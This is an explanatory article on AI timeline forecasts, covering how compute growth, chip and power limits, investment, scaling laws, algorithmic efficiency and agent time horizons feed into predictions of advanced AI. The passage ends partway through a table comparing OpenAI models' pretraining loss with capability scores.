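# AI timelines from compute scaling and autonomous agents

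## What these forecasts predict and how the argument runs

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or begin to change the world on a large scale. Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to judge how long they have to prepare. Some forecasters survey experts or run prediction markets. Others build models from measurable quantities, and since 2020 several of the most influential models have started from the computing power that goes into AI systems. Newer models also factor in how much work AI systems can do on their own, because part of that work is building better AI.

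### Training, inference and agents

These forecasts concern neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers until the network does something well. Developers first train the network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but is unreliable at following instructions. Most developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running a model after training, for example to answer a question or write software.

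All of this takes computing power, or "compute", which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to make a model, and inference compute is the computing power used to run it afterwards. The totals are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, so forecasters multiply raw compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. If a company trains a model with ten times the compute of some reference year, and its methods are three times as efficient as that year's, the model has thirty times the effective compute.

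An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools, without a person directing each step. A chatbot asked to repair a program suggests a change, while an agent opens the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. An agent can do hours of a worker's daily work, and a company with enough inference compute can run thousands of copies at once.

### Which event the date belongs to

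Most public discussion is about "AGI", artificial general intelligence, which has no single definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, lists eight. Language models drafted the review's prose and staff checked it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has mostly replaced the term with narrower milestones, set out in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The definitions below of the Automated Coder, TED-AI and superintelligence come from that group. Holden Karnofsky proposed the term "transformative AI" in 2016 while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

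| Event | What has to be true | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Whether AI can also judge which experiments are worth running |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Physical work, and whether anyone outside the developer has access |
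| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI leads the best humans by twice the margin by which they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | How anyone would measure that margin |
| Transformative AI | AI has changed the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did | Which abilities brought the change about |

These events could be years apart, so forecasts can appear to conflict just because they date different events. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a computer scientist forecasts AGI by 2030, and an economist forecasts no major effect on employment until 2045. They may have read the same papers and drawn the same trend lines, and both may be right. The computer scientist is predicting when the first such system will exist, possibly only inside the company that built it, while the economist is predicting when enough firms will have reorganised around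 such systems to change labour statistics. When American factories adopted electricity, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Whether AI will be as slow is a separate dispute. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and capable AI might help with its own deployment.

Survey answers show that a forecast date can depend heavily on the event chosen, and apparently also on how that event is phrased. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave medians of 2047 and 2116 for two descriptions of advanced AI. The AI Futures Project reports that the earlier date was for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and the later one was for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time that economic deployment takes, but whether an occupation is automatable depends on what machines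 could do, not on what firms will do. Machines that beat people at every task could presumably fill every occupation, so much of the 69-year gap looks like an effect of phrasing, and neither date deserves much weight.

Other disagreements remain even when forecasters define their terms carefully. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. They differ crucially on how strongly rising benchmark scores indicate progress towards human-level AI. Two people who disagree about this step in the argument could forecast identical scores for next year and still predict dates for human-level AI that are decades apart.

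### The chain of argument

That argument has six links, and each has its own main doubt.

1. Compute grows, as developers buy more and better chips and devote more of them to each new model. Limits on chip production, investment or energy could slow that growth in the near future.
2. Models improve as effective compute rises: they predict text more accurately and score higher on tests. Neither prediction accuracy nor test scores have a clear relationship to general intelligence.
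3. Agents built on better models complete longer tasks, which researchers track with a measure called the time horizon, the length of task in skilled human working time that an agent can be expected to finish. Nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would mean that an agent could replace a software engineer.
4. Agents take over AI research, starting with the coding. Research also requires "research taste", the ability to choose directions and learn from experiments, and this may lag behind coding skill.
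5. Research accelerates, because each generation of AI helps to build a better one. Ideas may get harder to find, and experiments may run short of compute, faster than the extra AI labour can make up for.
6. The economy changes as capable AI spreads into ordinary work. Regulation, a shortage of robots and the slowness with which organisations adjust could hold this back for decades.

Links four and five feed back into link two, which is why many of these forecasts bend upwards instead of following a straight trend.

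Critics of detailed scenarios object that a series of plausible steps can be implausible as a whole. They are right that the odds fall with each step. If each of the six links had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all six would have only a 26 percent chance of holding. But the objection weakens the case for early dates more than the case for the chain itself, because most of the doubts listed above concern speed. Slower chip production delays the later links without breaking them, and research that AI only partly automates still moves faster than research without AI. The last link also does not strictly depend on the two before it, since AI could transform the economy through ordinary improvement, with human researchers in charge throughout.

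### How compute became the basis of forecasting

Forecasters compared computers with brains long before anyone trained a language model. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second a brain performs and predicted that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The method is weak because a computer as fast as a brain still has to learn what a brain has learned.

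In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) asked instead how much compute it would take to train a transformative system. Nobody could measure that, so Cotra used several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors: the computing power of the human brain, the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, and the computation performed over all of evolution. The resulting estimates differed by many orders of magnitude. The evolution anchor had a median requirement of about 10^41 FLOP. Cotra assigned 90 percent of the probability to the anchors and 10 percent to the possibility that all of them were too low.

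The other half of the model projected how much compute developers could afford, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. The probability of transformative AI by a given year was then roughly the probability that affordable compute would exceed the requirement by that year. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes this step as treating compute as a key bottleneck, which replaces the vaguer question of when transformative AI will arrive with a concrete quantity. *Biological Anchors*, a long review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the model gave a 10 percent chance by 2031 and a median of around 2050.

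Two years later Cotra moved that median to about 2040, partly because algorithms had improved faster than the report assumed. For the evolution anchor, the model assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement only once every two years. The same blog's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), credits the report with foreseeing the AI boom and the importance of scale, so the general approach has held up better than the predicted date.

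Cotra's report treated AI mainly as the product of research. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, also assumed that ability rises continuously with training compute and better algorithms, but modeled AI as doing some of the research too. The model uses a brain-based estimate of the compute that full automation requires and divides AI research and development into many tasks. As effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) rises, AI does a larger share of these tasks. This adds to the research effort, which improves the software and raises effective compute again. An equation from growth economics converts effort into progress, with each further gain requiring more effort than the last.

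At Davidson's own settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040, but its forecast of takeoff speed drew more attention. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises that forecast as about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with clearly superhuman AI within a further year. Compute and algorithms then both advanced faster than Davidson had assumed. The AI Futures Project reports that the same model, with newer data, gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

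In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that used earlier AI models, rather than the human brain, as the yardstick. According to the abstract of a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. Together they make effective compute grow tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold in four years. Changes such as turning a chatbot into an agent add further "unhobbling" gains. OpenAI's models took four years to go from GPT-2, which Aschenbrenner likened to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he likened to a smart high-schooler. Another jump of that size would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

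Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that the essays' claims of imminence rest on assumptions that need much more scrutiny. One easily missed assumption is that equal multiples of effective compute will keep producing equal advances in school age. The argument depends on this, but the school ages are an analogy, whereas the growth rates are measurements.

The three forecasts seem to run from 2050 through 2040 to 2027, but they date slightly different events, and Aschenbrenner called 2027 plausible without offering it as a median. All three are based on the view that effective compute sets the pace of progress. They differ on how much is enough, and no measurement has settled that.

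### What a median leaves out

Cotra's model produced a probability distribution, which gives a probability for every year, and most serious forecasts do the same. A single year in a headline is a summary of that distribution. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50 percent likely to have happened. The mode is the single most likely year. An 80 percent interval runs from the date by which the event is 10 percent likely to have happened to the date by which it is 90 percent likely.

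For AI, these summaries differ because the distributions are skewed. The event cannot happen in the past but could be decades away, so a long right tail makes the median later than the mode. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gives the example of a forecast for TED-AI by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027* and a well-known proponent of short timelines. The most likely year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential terms: 28 percent for the current one, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after and 24 percent for everything later. Under this forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a 65 percent chance of planning for the wrong one.

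Mixing up the summaries has already caused public confusion. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* group had pushed back its forecast. The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the articles had compared the old most likely year with the output of a new model at its median settings. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move, from 2028 to the end of 2030 in nine months, but by less than a reader would infer by taking 2027 as the starting point.

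A median also doesn't show how long the tail is. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, with a 10 percent chance by mid-2027 and a 90 percent chance by 2085. Another forecaster could have the same median but give a 90 percent chance by 2040. The two would have good reason to disagree about whether to start a project that needs twenty years.

Some forecasts are also conditional. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project stated that its dates now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. Someone who accepts all the technical estimates but thinks such a slowdown is likely should expect later dates.

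## How fast computing power is growing and what limits it

Growth in computing power can mean larger training runs, more AI chips, more capacity to run agents or bigger budgets, and these have grown at different rates. For years, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips. That cannot go on indefinitely, so any forecast that extends the training trend depends on how long training runs can keep growing faster than the chip supply.

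### Training runs, chips, agents and budgets

Training compute has the longest record. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives a rate of four- to fivefold a year over the same period. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates about fivefold a year, with a 90 percent interval from four to six. The largest recorded training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The trend is least certain after early 2025, because Epoch has little data on closed models since then.

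Chip sales are easier to follow, since manufacturers report revenue. Epoch AI converts chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 processor that performs about 10^15 operations a second. In October 2026 it estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Its older figure of 3.3-fold a year covers the total stock of chips since 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge. The two rates should converge, because a stock made up mostly of recently sold chips grows about as fast as sales do.

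Capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' raw arithmetic capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request carries 262,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of stored context and about 1,000 new ones. This work depends heavily on memory, and Epoch calculates that Nvidia's GB300 can do eight times as much of it as the older H200. However, a Russian news report on the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), says the GB300 reached only about half its calculated throughput in a check with the model Kimi K3. It also says Epoch expects growth to slow, since the next Nvidia platform should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

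OpenAI and Anthropic are adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, or about fourfold a year. Spending rises more slowly because newer chips do more per dollar. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent just over 40 percent as much as OpenAI in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic's quarterly spending would double, from about $3 billion in early 2026 to $6 billion in the next quarter.

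### How a training run can outgrow the chip supply

The compute in one training run is a product of several factors:

training compute = world chip stock × the lab's share of it × the part of that share used for the run × the length of the run × utilisation

At the end of 2025 the world had perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, and OpenAI used about 1.7 million of them. If OpenAI had put a tenth of those on one training run for 60 days at 30 percent utilisation (the fraction of the chips' rated speed that the run achieves), each of the 170,000 chips would have done 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 5.2 million seconds. The run would have used about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, half of Grok 4's total.

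Growth rates multiply in the same way. If the chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year and training compute grows four- to fivefold, the other factors, which all have upper limits, must together contribute 1.6- to 2-fold growth a year.

Longer training runs account for a good part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. If the trend continues, runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 2025 to 2029. However, runs may have already stopped getting longer. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* gives Epoch's breakdown of growth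 since 2018 as 1.7-fold a year from more chips, 1.5-fold from longer runs and 1.4-fold from faster chips. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would fall from 4.5-fold a year to threefold.

A lab can also take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the operational stock at the end of 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20 percent and their stock quadruples each year while the world's triples, so their share reaches about 80 percent within five years. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, their share reaches that level in three years.

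The share of a lab's compute that goes into a single training run is the hardest factor to predict, and it can fall. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to market pressure, since a larger one would have taken longer, and expected OpenAI to return to larger runs later. Most research compute goes to experiments, so a lab could move some of it to the final run, leaving less for experiments.

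A rough calculation suggests that, under these ceilings, training compute could grow faster than the chip stock only until 2028 or 2029. According to *AI in 2030* (2025), a frontier run occupied about 2.5 percent of the world's installed capacity. If a single lab eventually held a third of all chips and put half of them into one run, that run would occupy about 17 percent, almost seven times as much. If the share grows 1.6- to 2-fold a year, it would reach that level in three to four years.

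### Chips and power

An AI processor combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data. Manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that packaging and memory, rather than the supply of logic dies, had limited chip production in 2025. By that spring there were too few chips to fill the data centres under construction, according to Ivan Chiam of the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. The price of renting an H100 had risen by around 30 percent since November, although the chip was four years old.

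Electricity was therefore not the tightest limit in early 2026, but it will become a serious one if training runs keep growing. The power drawn by a frontier run has grown 2.1-fold a year, and *AI in 2030* projects about 10 gigawatts for the largest runs of 2030, more than all but the largest power plants generate. OpenAI's internal forecast for all its sites and purposes in 2027 is only "low double-digit" gigawatts. A developer can spread one run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra, and can add gas generators or solar panels with batteries without waiting for the grid. These measures make a 10-gigawatt run conceivable, though Epoch acknowledges that runs above a few gigawatts may be impossible to organise by 2030.

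Growth in the computing capacity of the largest single data centre may already have paused. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But Epoch posts reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* forecast that no site will be meaningfully larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that capacity will return to trend around the end of that year. Local opposition and lawsuits also blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of American data-centre projects in 2025, according to one count cited by Hindustan Times.

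### Lead times and investors' money

Epoch AI's Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in 2025 that growth will slow simply because bigger investments take longer to become working compute. Their estimates of this lead time run from nothing to about five years:

| What the lab needs | Size of its compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
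| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times slow the growth of compute because investors are unsure of their returns. Few would fund a thousandfold expansion at once when they could fund a tenfold one, see what the resulting models earn and then decide about the next. Each round of growth then lasts at least as long as its lead time, and Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to that lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute when they wrote, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the added delays from each round push the date to about 2035.

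So far investors have not waited. OpenAI's plan to triple its spending in 2026 implies faster growth than the 2.2-fold a year that the calculation starts from. Labs have also found ways around long construction times. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Anthropic later avoided construction altogether by renting all of it, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. But renting only moves existing chips from one lab to another. The real test of the argument will come when labs have few chips left to rent from each other and growth depends on new factories. Even then, the effect could be smaller than Edelman and Ho expect, since they allow that lead times may lengthen only half as much.

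Money could run short before that. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. The hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, have increased their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. If total AI spending grew at that rate for four more years, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, about 8 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that by mid-2026, capital spending at five hyperscalers was on course to exceed their cash from operations before the end of the year. Further growth therefore increasingly depends on borrowing.

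Revenue growth is the main reason to think lenders will keep lending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But once the leading labs are using most of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require total AI investment to more than double every year. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

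### The inference shortage

Labs also need chips to serve their customers, and agents use far more of them than chatbots do. When a model writes, the chips must read the whole model from memory for each new token. One read can serve many users at once, but the chips must also read each user's stored context. Long tasks build up more context, so the chips can serve fewer users at a time.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how input length affects the number of tokens that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40 percent of the world's supply, could produce. It assumed that every Blackwell chip sold by the end of 2025 was running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000, as in a long coding session. Epoch estimated demand at 200 million to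 4 billion tokens a second, so the chips could easily serve short requests but perhaps not all the agents people wanted to run.

Demand for computing power was growing about tenfold a year, while supply grew 3.4-fold. The demand figure is uncertain because it counts tokens from small and large models alike, and some of the growth comes from small models becoming good enough for more uses. It is more certain that demand was outgrowing supply, since companies were already rationing computing power. In March 2026 OpenAI closed its video generator Sora, partly to free up chips, and Anthropic began limiting use at busy times. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reports that the hourly rent for a Blackwell chip rose 48 percent in two months, to $4.08. Bank of America analysts expected demand for the services of CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company,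 to exceed supply until at least 2029.

Customer demand for inference could therefore slow training by taking chips away from it. *AI in 2030* argues that it won't, because a lab can trade one kind of compute for the other. A better-trained model needs less inference to reach the same quality, and current evidence suggests that ten times the training compute cuts the inference needed by a factor of about ten. A lab that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could get the same results with 10 of each, so it has good reason to keep the two roughly balanced. This argument is persuasive over several years, but in any given month a lab with a queue of paying customers cannot wait for its next model. At OpenAI, inference's share of compute rose to about half in 2025.

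### Can the trend last until 2030?

Epoch makes its most optimistic case in *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. The report projects that training compute will keep growing four- to fivefold a year, and that the largest models of 2030 will be trained with about 10^29 operations. It finds no technical obstacle that clearly stops this growth. Public text written by people may run out before 2030, but images, video and model-generated text could take its place. Investment is the largest uncertainty, though spending plans already cover the clusters needed until 2028, and AI companies' revenues would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if they keep growing two- to threefold a year.

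This only partly conflicts with Edelman and Ho's forecast, which is about a lab's total compute. They accept that training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if labs gave them a larger share of that total. The 2026 analysis of the labs' chip shares falls between the two, with rapid growth for a few years and then a slowdown unless the economy changes.

The 2030 target of 10^29 operations is also easier to reach than the trend implies. Epoch describes it as 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when it wrote, but it is only 200 times what Grok 4 used in mid-2025. Growth of 2.9-fold a year would get there by mid-2030. If training compute had grown only as fast as chip sales since 2025, at 2.5-fold a year, with every other factor held constant, the first run of that size would come in 2031. The slowdown these limits suggest would therefore delay the next few-hundredfold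 increase in training compute by only a year or two. The delays would become long for later increases, especially if chip production also slows.

### What a slowdown would do to agents

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress in AI agents. It uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that AI can complete with a given reliability. For software tasks at 50 percent reliability, it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

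Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute (algorithmic efficiency A times training compute C):

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute that a lab spends on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. The equation has no term for researchers. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, settles at λ/β times that rate, so halving the growth of experimental compute eventually halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training compute and experimental compute grow together. Since the time horizon and OpenAI's total research compute both grew at roughly constant rates in the past, they conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving compute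 growth also halves growth in the time horizon.

The first equation was checked on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training methods are nearly the same and only the amount of compute varies. For most of the models, time horizons were inferred from benchmark scores. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after a correction for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. The slope, about 0.45, means that ten times the training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, a possible sign of diminishing returns.

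Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's September 2025 projections, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these projections, an agent that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period. When the researchers allowed for diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability grew from two years to seven.

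These delays depend on the claim that slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. The experiment does not test this claim, because it compares models that share the same algorithms and so cannot show where better algorithms come from. The historical record is not much help either, because compute, research staff and algorithmic efficiency all rose together. *AI in 2030* finds only "some evidence" that new algorithms depend on more compute, and calls this a key uncertainty.

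Recent history also fits the model poorly. Epoch AI finds that growth in the time horizon sped up by about 40 percent in October 2024. It also finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, its combined scale of benchmark results, has grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The chip surge of 2023 may explain some of this acceleration, after a lag. But the acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, and a model driven by compute alone leaves out new methods that raise the growth rate.

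Whitfill and colleagues also test a version in which human researchers contribute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50, so human labour makes little difference. AI labour could make much more. If research labour grew 4.6-fold a year, as agent capacity did in the year to mid-2026, the same equation would give a loss at most half as large. That calculation is generous because it treats agents as interchangeable with researchers and ignores that agents also run on chips. It still shows that the long delays require compute growth to slow before agents can do much of the research.

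## How computing power turns into more capable models

Researchers can predict fairly well how much better a model will get at predicting text if they train it with ten times the compute, but they can't predict which abilities it will gain. Since 2024, much of AI progress has also come from a later stage of training, whose gains text-prediction scores don't measure. Forecasters therefore now have to track two kinds of scaling with different returns.

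### The scaling law

A base model gives every possible next token a probability. Its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction. A loss of 0.69 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of one half.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that loss falls as a power of model size, data and compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11 percent. On logarithmic axes the relationship is close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, so developers can use it for planning. They fit the line to a series of small, cheap models and then, according to the online textbook chapter *Scaling Laws*, commit a year of cluster time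 based on its extrapolation.

Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that forecasters still use:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. E is a floor set by the part of the text that no model could predict. The second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third is the penalty for too little training text. Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, because each parameter takes part in about six operations per token.

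The two teams disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. With ten times as much compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann's would have increased both about 3.2-fold. Hoffmann's team tested their rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on about a fifth as much text.

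At Chinchilla's size, the formula gives penalties of 0.08 and 0.16 and a loss of about 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly, shrinks the penalties to 0.06 and 0.12 and lowers the loss to about 1.86. The model's typical probability for the right token rises from 14.4 to 15.5 percent. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.07 and the second by 0.05, and each later reduction is about 70 percent as large as the one before. Epoch AI researchers re-fitted the same data in 2024 and got different constants, with which the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.05 and returns still diminish.

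### Why the loss does not reveal the abilities

A gain of one percentage point in accuracy can matter, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them are easy. Suppose one token in a thousand is a step of real reasoning, and a better model raises the probability of predicting that token correctly from 1 to 90 percent. The model has gained an important ability, yet its average loss has fallen by less than 0.005. Slightly better guesses at common words could lower the loss fifteen times as much.

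A second complication is that an ability can seem to appear suddenly in tests that score only whole long tasks, even though the model is improving gradually. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time finishes a 20-step task about 1 percent of the time. Its completion rate rises to 12 percent at 90 percent accuracy per step, and to 54 percent at 97 percent.

Developers have therefore mostly discovered a model's abilities after training it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI post, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recalls that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples and that GPT-4 could reason productively in writing. He adds that it was not at all clear in advance that such abilities would appear at particular levels of loss.

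### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

The formula holds for one set of training methods, so forecasters also have to track gains in algorithmic efficiency. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three annual growth rates: compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold as hardware improves, investment grows 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year. If that rate continued, effective compute would be about 1,000 times greater by the end of the decade.

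The efficiency figure is the least certain of the three. The most direct way to estimate it is to train models with old and new methods to the same level of performance and compare the compute used. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, has fallen about threefold a year. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* covers a smaller example, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold gain, or between four- and sixfold a year.

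Other estimates are based on benchmark scores across many models, and Genewein and colleagues cite one of about sixfold a year. Over four years, a threefold yearly rate compounds to 81-fold and a sixfold rate to about 1,300-fold, a difference of more than an order of magnitude.

Estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Those based on benchmarks count everything that raises scores, including better data and better training after the base model is finished, while those based on loss count only better text prediction. Researchers also count different improvements. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, objects that one study tested only six techniques, most of them already standard. The study left out many that DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 used, such as dividing a model into hundreds of specialised parts and running only a few of them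 for each token. Testing a short list of techniques one at a time can easily miss much of the total gain.

The size of the training run matters too, because some methods save more compute at larger scales. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls with training compute C as C^−0.10 under an old method and as C^−0.12 under a new one. If the new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 at one scale, it cuts it by a factor of 100 in a run 100,000 times larger. So volunteers testing the method on a small model and a company testing it on a giant one could both measure the gain correctly and get very different results.

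Better methods can outweigh a large difference in raw compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures from Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer. That is less than a fifth of what xAI used to train Grok 4 a year earlier. Grok 4 scores 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while every Claude model that Epoch scored between February and July 2026 reached at least 152. A forecast based only on training compute would have wrongly ranked Grok 4 above most of these Claude models.

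It is unclear how ability grows with effective compute. Genewein and colleagues point out that if each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, tenfold annual growth in compute produces only steady progress. The same growth would make ability grow explosively if ability were proportional to effective compute. They consider anything in between possible.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

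In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI trained them to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewarded reasoning that led to correct answers. Over many rounds, the model gets better at checking its own steps and going back when one fails. This gave developers two new ways to use compute: running more reinforcement learning, and letting the finished model reason for longer on each problem.

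Neither shows up in pretraining loss, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, which IT之家 reports, sets their losses beside their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
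| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

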